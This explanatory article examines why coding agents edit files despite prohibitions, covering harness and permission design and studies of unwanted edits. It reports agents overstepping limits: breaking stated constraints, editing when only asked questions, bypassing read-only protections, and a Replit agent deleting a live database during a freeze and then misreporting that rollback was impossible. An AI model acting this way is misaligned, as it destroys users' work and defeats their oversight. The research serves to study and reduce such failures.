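# Why coding agents edit code after being told not to: negative instructions, system prompts and training

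## What does a coding agent read before it edits a file?

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read, edit and run code over many steps. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and the open-source OpenCode. A programmer starts one in a project folder and types a request in ordinary English, and the agent searches the files, changes some of them and runs the tests. Programmers also ask these agents questions, or ask for a diagnosis before deciding what to do. A recurring complaint is that the agent changed files when the user had told it to change nothing or had only asked a question. An instruction that forbids something is called a negative instruction, or prohibition. Any explanation of why prohibitions fail has to start with what was in the model's input when it produced the edit, and what could have stopped that edit from being written to disk.

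### The agent loop

The program in the terminal has two parts, a model and a harness. The model reads and generates text. The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the system prompt and the tools, carries out the model's tool calls and manages the model's context, the text available to it at a given moment. Anthropic writes in the product's glossary, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

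*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness and the model work together in Codex. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model generates either a reply to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. If it generates a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model generates a reply with no tool call. One turn runs from the user's message to that reply and can contain hundreds of tool calls.

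*Claude Code Demystified* (2026) shows a typical call from intercepted traffic, which contains the tool name "Read" and the path of a file, models.py. An edit has the same form. Claude Code's Edit tool replaces one string in a file with another, and its Write tool creates a file or overwrites it. The model only generates the calls. The lecture slides in UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals* stress that the disk does not change until the harness runs the tool.

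Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts" through four passes. The model first runs the tests and gets three failures, then reads two files, then edits one of them and reruns the tests, and finally answers in text. It generates its next step on each pass, with no edit scheduled in advance. Whenever the editing tool is available, the model can generate an edit call, whether the user wanted a repair or an explanation.

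The model keeps no memory between passes. Bolin explains that Codex resends the whole conversation with each request, so that the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. The model therefore receives a prohibition typed at the start of a session word for word on every pass, until the context is nearly full and the harness compacts it by replacing the earlier conversation with a summary.

### Roles and instruction surfaces

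Each message in the prompt has a role, a label for the kind of source it came from. OpenAI's documented format for its open-weight gpt-oss models has five roles. A short system message gives the model's identity, the date and the reasoning effort. The developer message contains the instructions and the definitions of added tools. User messages contain the input, assistant messages contain the model's replies and tool calls, and tool messages contain the results. OpenAI also ranks the roles to determine which takes priority in a conflict. Terms vary between vendors. Most people call the contents of OpenAI's developer message the system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that the harness places before the conversation.

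Messages with the "user" role can contain more than what the user typed. Codex uses the role for the project's written rules, the current folder and the type of shell. Claude Code does something similar with CLAUDE.md, the file where a team writes its conventions for the agent. In the trace in *Claude Code Demystified*, the contents of CLAUDE.md and the user's typed request are separate blocks of text in the same user message.

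Instructions reach the model from several such places, or instruction surfaces, with different authors.

| Instruction surface | Who writes it | Where it sits in the context |
|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions | The harness's vendor; third parties, for tools the user plugs in | At or near the top |
| System prompt | The harness's vendor; users can add to it or replace it | Before the conversation |
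| Project instruction file (CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md) | The user or the team, sometimes from a draft by the agent | Early in the conversation, usually under the user role |
| Skill descriptions (a skill is a stored set of instructions for one kind of job) | The vendor, the user or the maker of a plug-in | In Claude Code, early in the conversation; the full text loads when the model uses the skill |
| User messages | The person at the keyboard | In order of typing |

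A single row can contain text from several authors. An organisation, a user and a project can each have a CLAUDE.md, and Anthropic states that Claude Code joins all the files it finds end to end, from broadest to most specific. The harness also adds its own messages during a session, for instance when a file changes on disk. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns users that when the agent follows a rule they never wrote, such as adding a co-author line to a commit, the rule may have come from one of these.

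The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, the numbered fragments of text that it processes. In a complete example from OpenAI's format guide, a single string contains an instruction to use a friendly tone, three tool definitions, a question about the weather in San Francisco, the model's call to the weather tool and the tool's answer. Special markers show where each message begins and which role it has. Claude's interface accepts tools, the system prompt and messages as separate fields, but they also form one prompt, in that order, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*. The model therefore has no separate channel for rules. A prohibition is part of the same text as the source code and test output, inside a message labeled with its role.

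### One message, worked through

Suppose a user of Claude Code has just had the agent fix a bug, and now types: "Why is this function slow? Don't change anything." When the harness sends this off, the model has in front of it, in order:

1. The tool descriptions. They include tools for reading and searching files, a shell tool called Bash that can run any command, and Edit and Write.
2. The system prompt, with Anthropic's general directions on how to use the tools and how to answer.
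3. The project instruction file and the harness's other opening messages, such as the list of skills.
4. The earlier turns: the request to fix the bug, the files the model read, the edit it made, the test results and its closing reply.
5. The new message.

The top of the list is different in Codex. A system message that OpenAI's server controls comes first, followed by the tools, the harness's instructions, and a developer message about file permissions. The project's AGENTS.md and the note on the working folder come next.

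The user's request is a small part of what a coding agent reads before it edits a file. For a session that opens with a request to fix a login bug, Anthropic's *Explore the context window* gives representative sizes of 4,200 tokens for the system prompt, 1,800 for the project CLAUDE.md and 45 for the request. About 7,850 tokens load before the user types anything, and that total doesn't list the definitions of the built-in tools. Reading one source file adds another 2,400 tokens.

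The user's new message soon stops being the last item in the context. The user wrote "this function" without naming a file, so the model must work out which function that is from the earlier turns, or search for it. It will probably read a file or two and perhaps time the function, and the harness appends each result below the user's message. Once the model has enough information to explain why the function is slow, it also has enough to write a faster version, and the Edit tool is still listed at the top of the context.

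The process can stop short of an edit at several points. The harness can leave out the editing tools. In Claude Code, for example, a rule that denies a tool by its bare name removes the tool from the context. If the tools are present, the model may still write an explanation and make no edit call. If it does make one, the harness can refuse to run it or hold it until the user approves, depending on the settings. After a refusal, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and according to Anthropic it then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. The operating system can also block the write if the user has put the agent's commands in a sandbox that limits which files they may touch.

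### Instruction and permission

"Don't change anything" is an instruction that the model may or may not follow, and it affects only one of those points, the model's choice of what to generate. A permission is a setting that the harness or the operating system enforces, whatever the model generates. Anthropic states in its documentation that permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model"; what the user writes in a prompt or in CLAUDE.md shapes what the model attempts but does not change the rules.

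The harness loads CLAUDE.md in each session, so a user who moves a prohibition there from the chat need not retype it. But Anthropic describes the file's contents as context and doesn't guarantee strict compliance, so the move doesn't turn the prohibition into a permission rule. Writing it in capital letters or adding the word "never" doesn't either.

Written instructions and enforced settings often appear together, which makes them easy to confuse. Codex has one setting for what its commands may read and write and another for when it must ask for approval. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* treats both as configuration, separate from the prompt. Yet the harness also describes the current settings to the model in the developer message mentioned above, and adds a new message when the user changes them mid-session. The model can disregard that description, but the limit is still enforced. Plan mode, a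 setting in which the agent should investigate and propose but not edit, also comes with written instructions to the model. Anthropic's *Give Claude context* advises beginners to switch to plan mode first, then gives them a sample prompt that ends "Don't change anything yet."

Permissions also have limits. The University of Vermont tells its Claude Code users that the agent can reach a file through the built-in file tools or through the shell and any programs it starts. A control on one route does not automatically cover the other. Anthropic's rules against editing a given path also block the common shell commands that write to it, but not a Python script that opens the file itself. A rule that blocks the Edit tool also stays in force when the user's next message asks for the fix.

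### Four kinds of unwanted edit

Complaints about agents that "edit without asking" run together four different events.

The clearest case of an unwanted edit is one the user explicitly prohibited. The user wrote "Don't change anything", the instruction was in the model's context, and the model called the Edit tool anyway. Anyone who reads the transcript can point to the sentence that ruled out the edit.

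Without that sentence, the prompt is only "Why is this function slow?" If the agent then rewrites the function, it has broken no rule, but it has treated a question as a request. Anthropic's description of the loop notes that a question about the code might need only the gathering of context. But the harness receives questions and tasks in the same way. The *Codex Manual* gives two sample prompts, one asking for an explanation of how a module works and one asking for a new command-line option, and says that for both, Codex will call the model and perform the actions it indicates, including file edits. The model has to infer from the wording which of the two the user wants. The wording is sometimes ambiguous, as in "Why is this test still failing?", which can be a request for a reason or an impatient request for a repair.

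Other complaints arise when the user did ask for an edit. For example, a user asks for a bug fix, and the agent fixes the bug but also renames variables and reorganises a module. The user approved editing, so the dispute is over scope, and it can depend on what a sensible colleague would have thought the job included. UT Austin's slides describe a version in which the agent opens a session by disparaging the existing code, promises to clean it up, and then does a rewrite nobody requested. Users can narrow the scope in advance. The sample bug report in the *Codex Manual*, for instance, includes instructions to keep the fix minimal and not to change the shape of the API. An agent that then changes the API has broken a prohibition as well as exceeded its task.

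Finally, an agent can break a rule without any sign of this in its output beforehand, because a command it runs to measure or test something can change files as a side effect. A profiler run to find out why the function is slow may leave a results file in the project folder, and the test suite may regenerate its reference files. The user's own automation can also change files. Claude Code users can have a formatter run after every edit, and after a permitted one-line change it may reformat the rest of the file.

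The list of changed files looks the same in all of these cases, but the transcript usually distinguishes them because it records what the user asked for and which call did the writing. The test is whether the command's ordinary purpose was to alter the file, not which tool ran it. An agent can rewrite a source file with a one-line search-and-replace command in the shell, and that change is no more an accident than one made with the Edit tool. The prohibition itself is also somewhat vague. Most users who write "Don't change anything" would probably not mind a temporary file outside the project but would object to an edited function, and a newly installed profiling package falls somewhere in between. Anyone who counts violations has to decide how to classify such cases.

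## How often do coding agents make edits that users forbade or never requested?

The largest count of unwanted edits comes from developers' complaints. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 20,574 coding-agent sessions from 1,639 code repositories, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. About 60% of the sessions took place in a code editor such as Cursor and the rest in a terminal, mostly with Claude Code. All come from developers who had published their chat histories or agreed to public logging.

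The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer pushed back. The model read each session as a whole and recorded every such episode, with quotations. In a second pass, it discarded the records whose quotations did not support the complaint, which left 16,118 of 29,896. Two experts checked 200 of these and accepted 93%. GPT-5.4 then labeled each episode by the form of failure, its cause, the damage and how the episode ended. An episode could involve more than one form of failure.

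In 38.33% of the episodes, the agent violated a constraint that the developer had stated. The figure was 49.49% in terminals and 32.26% in editors. In 10.20% of episodes, the agent went beyond the request on its own initiative, which Tang and colleagues call overreach.

### What the complaint figures measure

These percentages are shares of complaints, not of sessions or instructions. They correspond to about 6,200 violated constraints, or 30 per 100 sessions, and about 1,640 cases of overreach, or 8 per 100. One session can contain several episodes, so the share of sessions affected is lower. Complaints of some kind are common, though, appearing in 34% of sessions that followed a complaint-free session in the same repository and 52% of those that followed a session with a complaint. Nobody counted the constraints that agents respected, so we can't tell from the logs how often agents violate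 a given prohibition.

The comparison between terminals and editors also depends on whether complaints are counted per message or per session. Developers complained about 5 times per 100 messages in terminals and 13 times in editors. Multiplying those rates by the share of complaints that concerned violated constraints gives roughly 2.5 such complaints per 100 messages in terminals and 4 in editors. Per 100 sessions, terminals had more, about 34 compared with 28 in editors, because terminal sessions run longer. Violated constraints make up a larger share of complaints in terminals partly because complaints about faulty code are much rarer there.

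The category is also wider than forbidden edits. It includes cases where agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them not to, ignored an existing to-do list, or marked a task as done without approval. Some cases are closer to unwanted edits, such as one where a developer asked only to allow empty values in a single database column and the agent turned this into a full migration workflow. The share of complaints about edits that a user explicitly prohibited is therefore at most 38.33%, and probably much lower.

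The causes that GPT-5.4 assigned explain little. It attributed 73.68% of the violated constraints to "instruction-following failure", a residual category for cases in which the agent received a clear instruction and did not follow it, which mostly restates the complaint. It attributed another 4.91% to default behaviour overriding an explicit preference, as when an agent added checks for unusual cases to a script that the developer wanted kept minimal. Across all episodes, it attributed only 4.30% to the loss of earlier context, and in 26.85% the cause was unclear from the log.

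In a sample of 100 episodes, GPT-5.4's labels matched the experts' agreed labels 84% of the time for the form of the failure and 72% for the cause. Before discussing the cases, the two experts had agreed on the cause in only 65% of them. Reviewers can see from a chat log that the agent had the instruction and broke it, but they usually can't separate the effect of the system prompt from that of training.

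The complaints are also a biased sample, because many developers undo a bad edit or fix a small bug without commenting, and those cases aren't counted. Overreach is especially easy to undo. Among overreach episodes with a visible ending, the developer took over the work in 13.33%, compared with 5.52% for all episodes. Tang and colleagues think developers still object more often to violated constraints and overreach than to minor coding errors, which would inflate their share of the complaints even though the total is too low.

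### Questions answered with edits

The overreach figure includes both agents that treated a question or a request for an explanation as permission to change code and agents that treated a narrow task as permission to edit more widely. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) measured how often models edit files when the user only asks questions.

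They took 100 real Claude Code sessions from public repositories, cut each one partway through and had DeepSeek V4 Flash continue it by playing the user and writing the results of the tool calls, so no real files changed. The model under test received the real history up to the cut, under a short imitation of Claude Code's system prompt. After the cut, every user message asked how to do something or why the code was as it was, such as "why is this slow?", and none asked for a change.

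The real history matters because capable models often recognise an artificial test and behave differently in it. A judge model compared the continuations, and the sessions they came from, with other real sessions. It picked the continuations as more realistic 42% of the time and the sessions they came from 43% of the time.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 edited files in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one session, the user asked why Kimi K3 had chosen a silent fallback instead of letting a run fail, and whether the code would create a duplicate task. The model agreed with both concerns and edited three files, including a change the user had never raised. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered a question about feasibility with "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally."

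At least one unrequested edit came after the model had recognized that the user was asking a question. When a user asked about a better way to handle Docker builds, Kimi K3 wrote in its reasoning, "This is a question, but it might be inviting a solution". It then worked on a design at length and edited the file.

It is less certain how much these edits would have bothered a user. A human annotator reviewed ten of the question-only transcripts without seeing the judge model's verdicts, and reached the same verdict on seven. In the other three, the agent had edited only comments, Markdown files or a context document, which the annotator did not count as edits. Lim and Neo kept their stricter rule, which counts any file created, changed or deleted. Under the annotator's definition, the judge's estimated precision is 0.55, so nearly half of the flagged sessions might not count, though ten transcripts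 are too few to determine the proportion.

Two features of the study's design probably raise the rates. Each continuation allowed up to three exchanges, so the figures are per session, and the rate per question is likely to be lower. The researchers also kept only sessions in which the agent had written all the code. Users who delegate that much have presumably been asking for changes all along, so treating their next question as a request is somewhat reasonable.

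The results have other limits. Every session history came from Claude Code, but no Claude model was tested, and a model may act differently when it continues another model's work. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, belongs to the same family as one of the models it judged. Each model was tested on 100 sessions, so the 95% interval for Kimi K3 runs from about 23% to 41%. The gap between Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Terra is too large to be due to chance, but the exact figures could easily shift by several percentage points.

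### Edits against a stated rule

Lim and Neo also used the same 100 sessions to test the effect of an explicit rule. In this test, the task seemed to require changing a read-only file. Without a written rule about such files, each of the three models took steps to bypass the protection in 87 to 94 sessions. With a rule in CLAUDE.md against editing read-only files, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped entirely, while Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 sessions.

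The written prohibition therefore had a very large effect, even on behaviour that was nearly universal without it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models don't take in negative instructions. In at least one of the sessions where Kimi K3 still broke the rule, it also acknowledged the rule in its reasoning first. However, the rule was short and fitted the situation exactly, and the continuations were brief. A vaguer rule might work less well in a session of several hours.

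In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out the agent on Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want. According to Fortune (2025), the project was under a "code and action freeze" and the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. It still deleted the live database, which contained data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

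The user had explicitly prohibited this edit, although it affected data rather than source code. Lemkin first reported the incident in his own posts, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this unacceptable. The freeze was evidently only an instruction, since nothing stopped the command from running. In response, Replit began to separate development databases from production ones automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode for planning and chat only.

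When Lemkin questioned the agent afterwards, it said that it had panicked at empty query results. That reply is poor evidence of the cause, because a model generated it when asked to account for a failure. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he then recovered the data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes.

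### Requests that leave the target open

Many disputes begin with a change the user did want. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied what agents do when the request for such a change is incomplete. Its 69 tasks come from DevOps, the work of building, releasing and running software, and include deleting stale branches, clearing a build cache and rolling back a release. The researchers wrote each task in 32 ways, for a total of 2,208 requests. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the action (four levels), how exactly they named its object (four levels), and whether the action affected a contained system or a shared one where mistakes spread (two levels).

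The files, the tools and the correct action stayed the same across the 32 wordings, so differences in behaviour could be traced to the wording. The agents ran in isolated containers, without approval prompts. A script compared the state before and after each run, and checked the changes against a list of what the agent was supposed to change. It recorded an overstep if the agent changed the wrong object or did more than the task needed, for instance by using too broad a command on the right object.

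| Harness and model | Acted | Overstepped, all runs | Overstepped, when it acted | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

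The paper's abstract reports that agents crossed a boundary in 55.8–67.8% of runs, but the detailed results show that this range covers only runs in which the agent acted at all. Across all runs, the range is 27.0–46.3%.

Most of the harm came from requests that did not make clear which object to change. When the request named the object exactly, agents made the right change and no others in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. When the request was vaguest, using phrases such as "the old one" that fitted several objects, that figure was 8.6%, and agents changed something they should not have touched in 75.1% of the runs in which they acted. In the logs, agents inferred a plausible object from whatever was nearby and acted on it without checking. Vagueness about the action mattered less, since an agent that knew which object was meant could often work out what the user wanted.

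Agents were almost as likely to act when they could do more damage. They acted on 64.0% of requests involving shared or production systems and 65.5% of those involving contained systems. They refused outright in at most 2.5% of runs. When they did not act, they more often asked a question or stopped with an analysis or a plan.

How often the agent asked the user questions depended on both the model and the harness. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked often in both harnesses, and DeepSeek V4 hardly ever did. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model a dedicated way to do it, but they did not test this.

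The overall rates depend heavily on the mix of requests. Three quarters of the 2,208 requests left the target underspecified to some degree, and there is no reason to think ordinary users do so as often. The models were also small or older. Vagueness about the target can't explain all of the excess, because agents still exceeded the necessary scope in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted on a request that named the object exactly. Some of those cases are debatable, because the script counted only one action per task as correct, so a sensible alternative would have counted as an error.

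How often agents exceeded the scope also depended on the kind of system. They did so in 14.4% of runs on tasks such as closing issues, and in 37.6% on dependency settings, the files that list which outside packages a project uses. The rate was 77.2% on live infrastructure, because changing a shared setting there affects more than the object the user named. Users did not forbid edits in any of these requests, so the results show how agents fill gaps in a request. Measuring needless edits to code that is already correct requires a different test.

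### Deletions by accident

In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of their working files in 103 seconds. The account rests on that post, which has since disappeared, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*.

TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who asked a coding agent for a series of repairs to software that analysed stock-options data. The developer told the agent to copy the relevant files, work on the copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven jobs went smoothly. For the last, the agent had to replace an old test copy of the project with a fresh one, so it began deleting the old copy. That copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but link to another place on the disk, in this case the live files. The deletion followed those links and removed about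 55,550 files, only about 7,300 of which were meant to be deleted. It also destroyed the stored contents of the project's local Git repository, which might otherwise have been used to restore the files deleted by mistake.

The agent did what the user had told it not to do, but by accident. It deleted the live files as a side effect of a command meant for the test copy. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, a Czech news report, adds that the agent had written the cleanup script itself and had designed it not to follow symbolic links. Windows treats junctions, a similar kind of pointer, differently, and the script followed them. Denying the agent write access to the live folder could have prevented the deletion. Many of the replies on Reddit blamed the developer for having no remote backup.

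OpenAI found something similar when it investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI wrote that the deletions happened most often when Codex had full access and no sandbox. The model tried to set up a temporary home directory and then deleted the real one, which Sottiaux called "an honest mistake" (quoted in Willison (2026)).

Losses on this scale are rare among ordinary complaints. In 90.50% of the episodes in the logs that Tang and colleagues studied, the only harm to the developer was wasted effort and lost trust. Another 8.44% did damage that was easy to reverse, and eleven episodes, or 0.07%, did damage that was hard to reverse. In most of these eleven, the agent had crossed an explicit limit on its authority, for instance by finalising a release without confirmation, or by rewriting the Git history and deleting uncommitted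 work, rather than causing an accident like the one with the junction.

### Are newer models better?

Complaints became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, with significantly fewer episodes per developer message in the logs. Over the same period, the share of complaints about violated constraints grew in both editors and terminals, while the share about overreach shrank. This doesn't show that agents broke more constraints than before, because other faults, such as wrong code, may have declined faster. The trend for overreach is clearer, because both the total number of complaints per message and overreach's share of them fell. Better models are only one possible reason for the decline, since most of the logs don't record which model was running and developers' habits also changed over those months.

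Model developers have acknowledged the problem in their own reports. Lim and Neo quote Moonshot on the "excessive proactiveness" of Kimi K3, Anthropic on "rare instances" in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to circumvent restrictions to pursue a user's goal, and OpenAI on cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what the user had authorised in order to keep a task running. The quoted passages don't include rates.

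Tenten, a developer blog, reports that unintended behaviour in OpenAI's internal safety test of computer use fell from 22.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.4% with GPT-6 Astra. With a setting called Auto-Review switched on, the rates were 4.3% and 1.8%, so turning it on lowered the older model's rate nearly as much as switching to the newer model did. The test covers computer use, so its results do not show how often the models make forbidden code edits. OpenAI (2026) updated some of the alignment evaluations in GPT-6 Astra's system card, its published safety report, after the model's release, so figures from different versions may not be comparable.

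None of the logs, continued sessions or DevOps tests includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. A later release date is by itself weak evidence that a model will leave files alone. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, after the period when complaints fell, but it edited files in nearly a third of the sessions where the user had only asked questions.

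## Is "do not" harder for a model to follow than "do"?

One popular explanation for forbidden edits is that language models are bad at handling the word "not". Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, traces this idea to tests of BERT and similar models, an older kind that fills in missing words. Kassner and Schütze reported in 2020 that these models struggled to tell negated sentences from non-negated ones. In 2022, Hossain and colleagues found similar failures when models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

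Those results are now mostly of historical interest, because they measured comprehension in models that did not take instructions from users. Current coding models seem to understand a ban well enough, judging by the strong effect of the written rule in Lim and Neo's read-only test.

A newer version of the claim is that a prohibition backfires because it names what it forbids. Users have often noticed chatbots using a word after being told to avoid it.

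### What happens to a forbidden word

Rana studied this effect in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. Each of 2,500 prompts had one natural one-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. The model answered each prompt 16 times with an instruction not to use that word and 16 times without it.

The model broke the prohibition more often when the forbidden word was a more likely answer to begin with. It used the word in 5% of answers when the word's default probability was below 20%, and in 44% when that probability was 80% or more. Rana fitted this curve to the results:

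P(violation) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P₀)

P₀ is the probability that the model gives the forbidden word without the negative instruction, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. The curve rises from about 5% to about 45%. It describes the averages well, but individual prompts vary widely around it.

Naming the forbidden word made it more likely in 27% of failures and 13% of successes, mostly where the word had been an unlikely answer. In another 40% of failures, the prohibition made the word noticeably less likely, but not enough to prevent it. In the remaining failures, the prohibition had little effect. Rana also tested whether failures happen because the model attends to "Paris" and overlooks "do not". The model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to the negation in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this can't be what causes the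 failures.

Qwen2.5-7B passes its input through 28 layers before it produces a word, and the cases where it obeyed the prohibition looked like those where it disobeyed until roughly the last six. In those layers, the feed-forward networks pushed toward the forbidden word and the attention components pushed against it. When the model disobeyed, the push toward the word was stronger and the push against it weaker. Rana then replaced the model's internal state in the late layers with the state from a run without the prohibition. This made the forbidden word up to 38 percentage points more likely in cases where the model had obeyed, and up to 15 points less likely where it had disobeyed. The second result suggests that the prohibition had made the word more likely in some of those cases.

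It is unclear how much of this applies to coding agents. The model is small by current standards, and each answer was a single word. Priming is probably a smaller problem for edits, because the harness describes the Edit tool to the model before the user mentions editing. The experiment shows that a prohibition fails more often against a strong default. It did not test a positive instruction, such as "answer with a description of the city", so it does not show that one would have worked better.

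### How a strong default defeats a prohibition

A short calculation shows how much the default can matter. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose a prohibition always lowers the log-odds of an edit by 4, which divides the odds by about 55. The figures below are hypothetical.

| Edit rate with no prohibition | Log-odds | Log-odds with the prohibition | Edit rate with the prohibition |
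|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.94 | −1.06 | 26% |
| 30% | −0.85 | −4.85 | 0.8% |

The prohibition is equally strong in both rows, but the agent would ignore it about one time in four in the first and almost never in the second. An edit rate of 30% is close to what Lim and Neo measured for Kimi K3 when users only asked questions. A rate near 95% is more plausible when a test is failing and the fix is obvious.

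A reduction of 4 is also realistic. In the read-only test, the written rule lowered Kimi K3's log-odds of bypassing the protection by 3.8 to 4.7, and it had a larger effect on the other two models.

However, real prohibitions clearly lower a word's probability more on some prompts than on others. Among Rana's prompts where the word had a default probability of at least 80%, the prohibition cut that probability by an average of 90 percentage points when the model obeyed and only 19 when it didn't. Part of that gap follows from how Rana defined failure, since a word that appears must have stayed fairly likely.

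A positive instruction such as "Leave every file as it is" also has to overcome the model's default to edit. If that default is the main obstacle, rules that oppose it should fail more often than rules that don't, whether they forbid an action or require one.

### Prohibitions and requirements in coding tasks

Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Harness-IF*, a benchmark from ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of TikTok's parent company. They ran each of 12 models three times on each of 60 coding tasks, for a total of 2,160 runs. Each task, such as fixing a bug in a server or updating part of a web page, is a conversation of several turns in a realistic project. The researchers gave the agent 25 to 35 rules per task, spread across all five instruction surfaces.

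Most coding benchmarks score only whether the agent completed the task. Harness-IF instead marks each rule as passed, failed or not applicable. For example, a rule about database changes doesn't apply to a run where the agent had no reason to make any. In all, the benchmark marked 256 different rules.

Huang and colleagues separated rules that an agent breaks by overstepping (bans and upper limits) from rules it breaks by falling short (requirements and minimums). Agents failed 20.8% of the 8,443 verdicts on the first group and 23.8% of the 27,306 verdicts on the second, so prohibitions were not harder as a class. Falling short accounted for 77.1% of all failures, mainly because the tasks contained more requirements.

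The bans and the requirements covered different matters, so this isn't a test of the same rule worded in two ways. The overstepping group included size limits as well as outright prohibitions. Some bans may have been easy to follow because no agent would have done the forbidden thing anyway.

Harness-IF addresses that last problem by separating the rules according to the models' default behaviour. Its basic measure is accuracy:

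Accuracy = passes ÷ (passes + failures)

Against-prior accuracy uses the same formula, but counts only against-default rules, those that ask for something other than what models do when nobody gives the instruction:

Against-prior accuracy = passes on against-default rules ÷ (passes + failures on against-default rules)

Verdicts of "not applicable" count in neither. Against-prior accuracy is meant to exclude passes that are coincidental. For example, an agent that happens to write short comments passes a rule requiring them even if the rule had no effect on it.

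| Model | Accuracy | Against-prior accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% | 78.6% | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 77.0% | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 78.5% | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.0% | 71.9% | 7.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8% | 75.2% | 3.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 76.7% | 71.7% | 5.1 |
| Hy3 | 76.2% | 70.8% | 5.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 76.1% | 70.0% | 6.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 69.8% | 5.6 |
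| MiniMax M2.7 | 73.6% | 67.7% | 5.9 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 73.6% | 66.1% | 7.4 |
| StepFun 3.5 | 72.1% | 66.2% | 5.9 |

Every model did worse on against-default rules than on the rules overall, by 3.6 to 7.4 points. These gaps understate the difference because the accuracy column includes the against-default rules, which account for just over half of the verdicts. On average, models scored about 12 points lower on against-default rules than on all the other rules.

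One failure in the study closely resembles the complaints about coding agents. Two agents wrote an extra documentation file although a rule explicitly prohibited it. The task invited an explanation, so following the rule meant leaving out something the agents would normally write.

### How far to trust the verdicts

The labels for default behaviour are imperfect. The researchers ran tasks on nine models without the rule and labelled the rule when at least five models behaved the same way. This labelled 287 of the 642 rules in the full library, and most of the other labels came from earlier curation. Five of the 12 models tested were also used for labelling, but the gap was about the same in both groups, at 6.1 points for those five and 5.6 for the other seven.

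The automated judge is a bigger weakness. GPT-5.2 took part in 86.8% of the verdicts, each decided by a majority of three votes. When Claude Opus 4.7 judged a sample of the same cases, the two judges agreed on 62.1% of the 116 comparable verdicts. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.163, where 1 is perfect agreement. In an earlier audit of a similar setup, human reviewers agreed with the automated verdict 69.0% of the time.

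The gap for against-default rules also appears in the verdicts that scripts decided instead of the judge, for instance by searching for a pattern in a file. Among those verdicts, the gap averaged 13.1 points and was positive for all 12 models. The larger figure isn't a better estimate, because the scripts checked a different mix of rules, but it supports the direction of the gap. The three-point difference between prohibitions and requirements is much less certain. It doesn't suggest that prohibitions are harder, and it is too small to show that they are easier.

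Other work also points to models' default habits. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, Tang (2026) of Tencent tested 11 models on rules such as which framework to use. Models followed conventional rules at least 99% of the time, while some rules that opposed their habits failed in every case. Many of the rules that opposed their habits were requirements, such as using a particular method to style a web page, and styling rules accounted for most of the failures. Writing the rules as full sentences, short phrases or coded tags made no detectable difference. The models also described rules correctly in their plans and then broke them in the code.

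Rules that go against a model's default are not always hard to follow, though. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol projects in which all six existing examples used one convention, and measured how often the models adopted the opposite one. Without guidance, they adopted it in none of 60 trials. With a written rule, they adopted it in working code in 59 of 60. In a separate experiment, the rule worked in all 60 trials when it was in the task description and in all 60 when it was in the project instruction file.

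Each of those rules was specific and concerned the code the agent had to write, whereas agents in Harness-IF had to follow dozens of rules at once. The agent could also follow the rule and still finish its task. A ban on edits often keeps the agent from finishing, because it has found the fault but isn't allowed to fix it.

### Advice on wording, and the evidence for it

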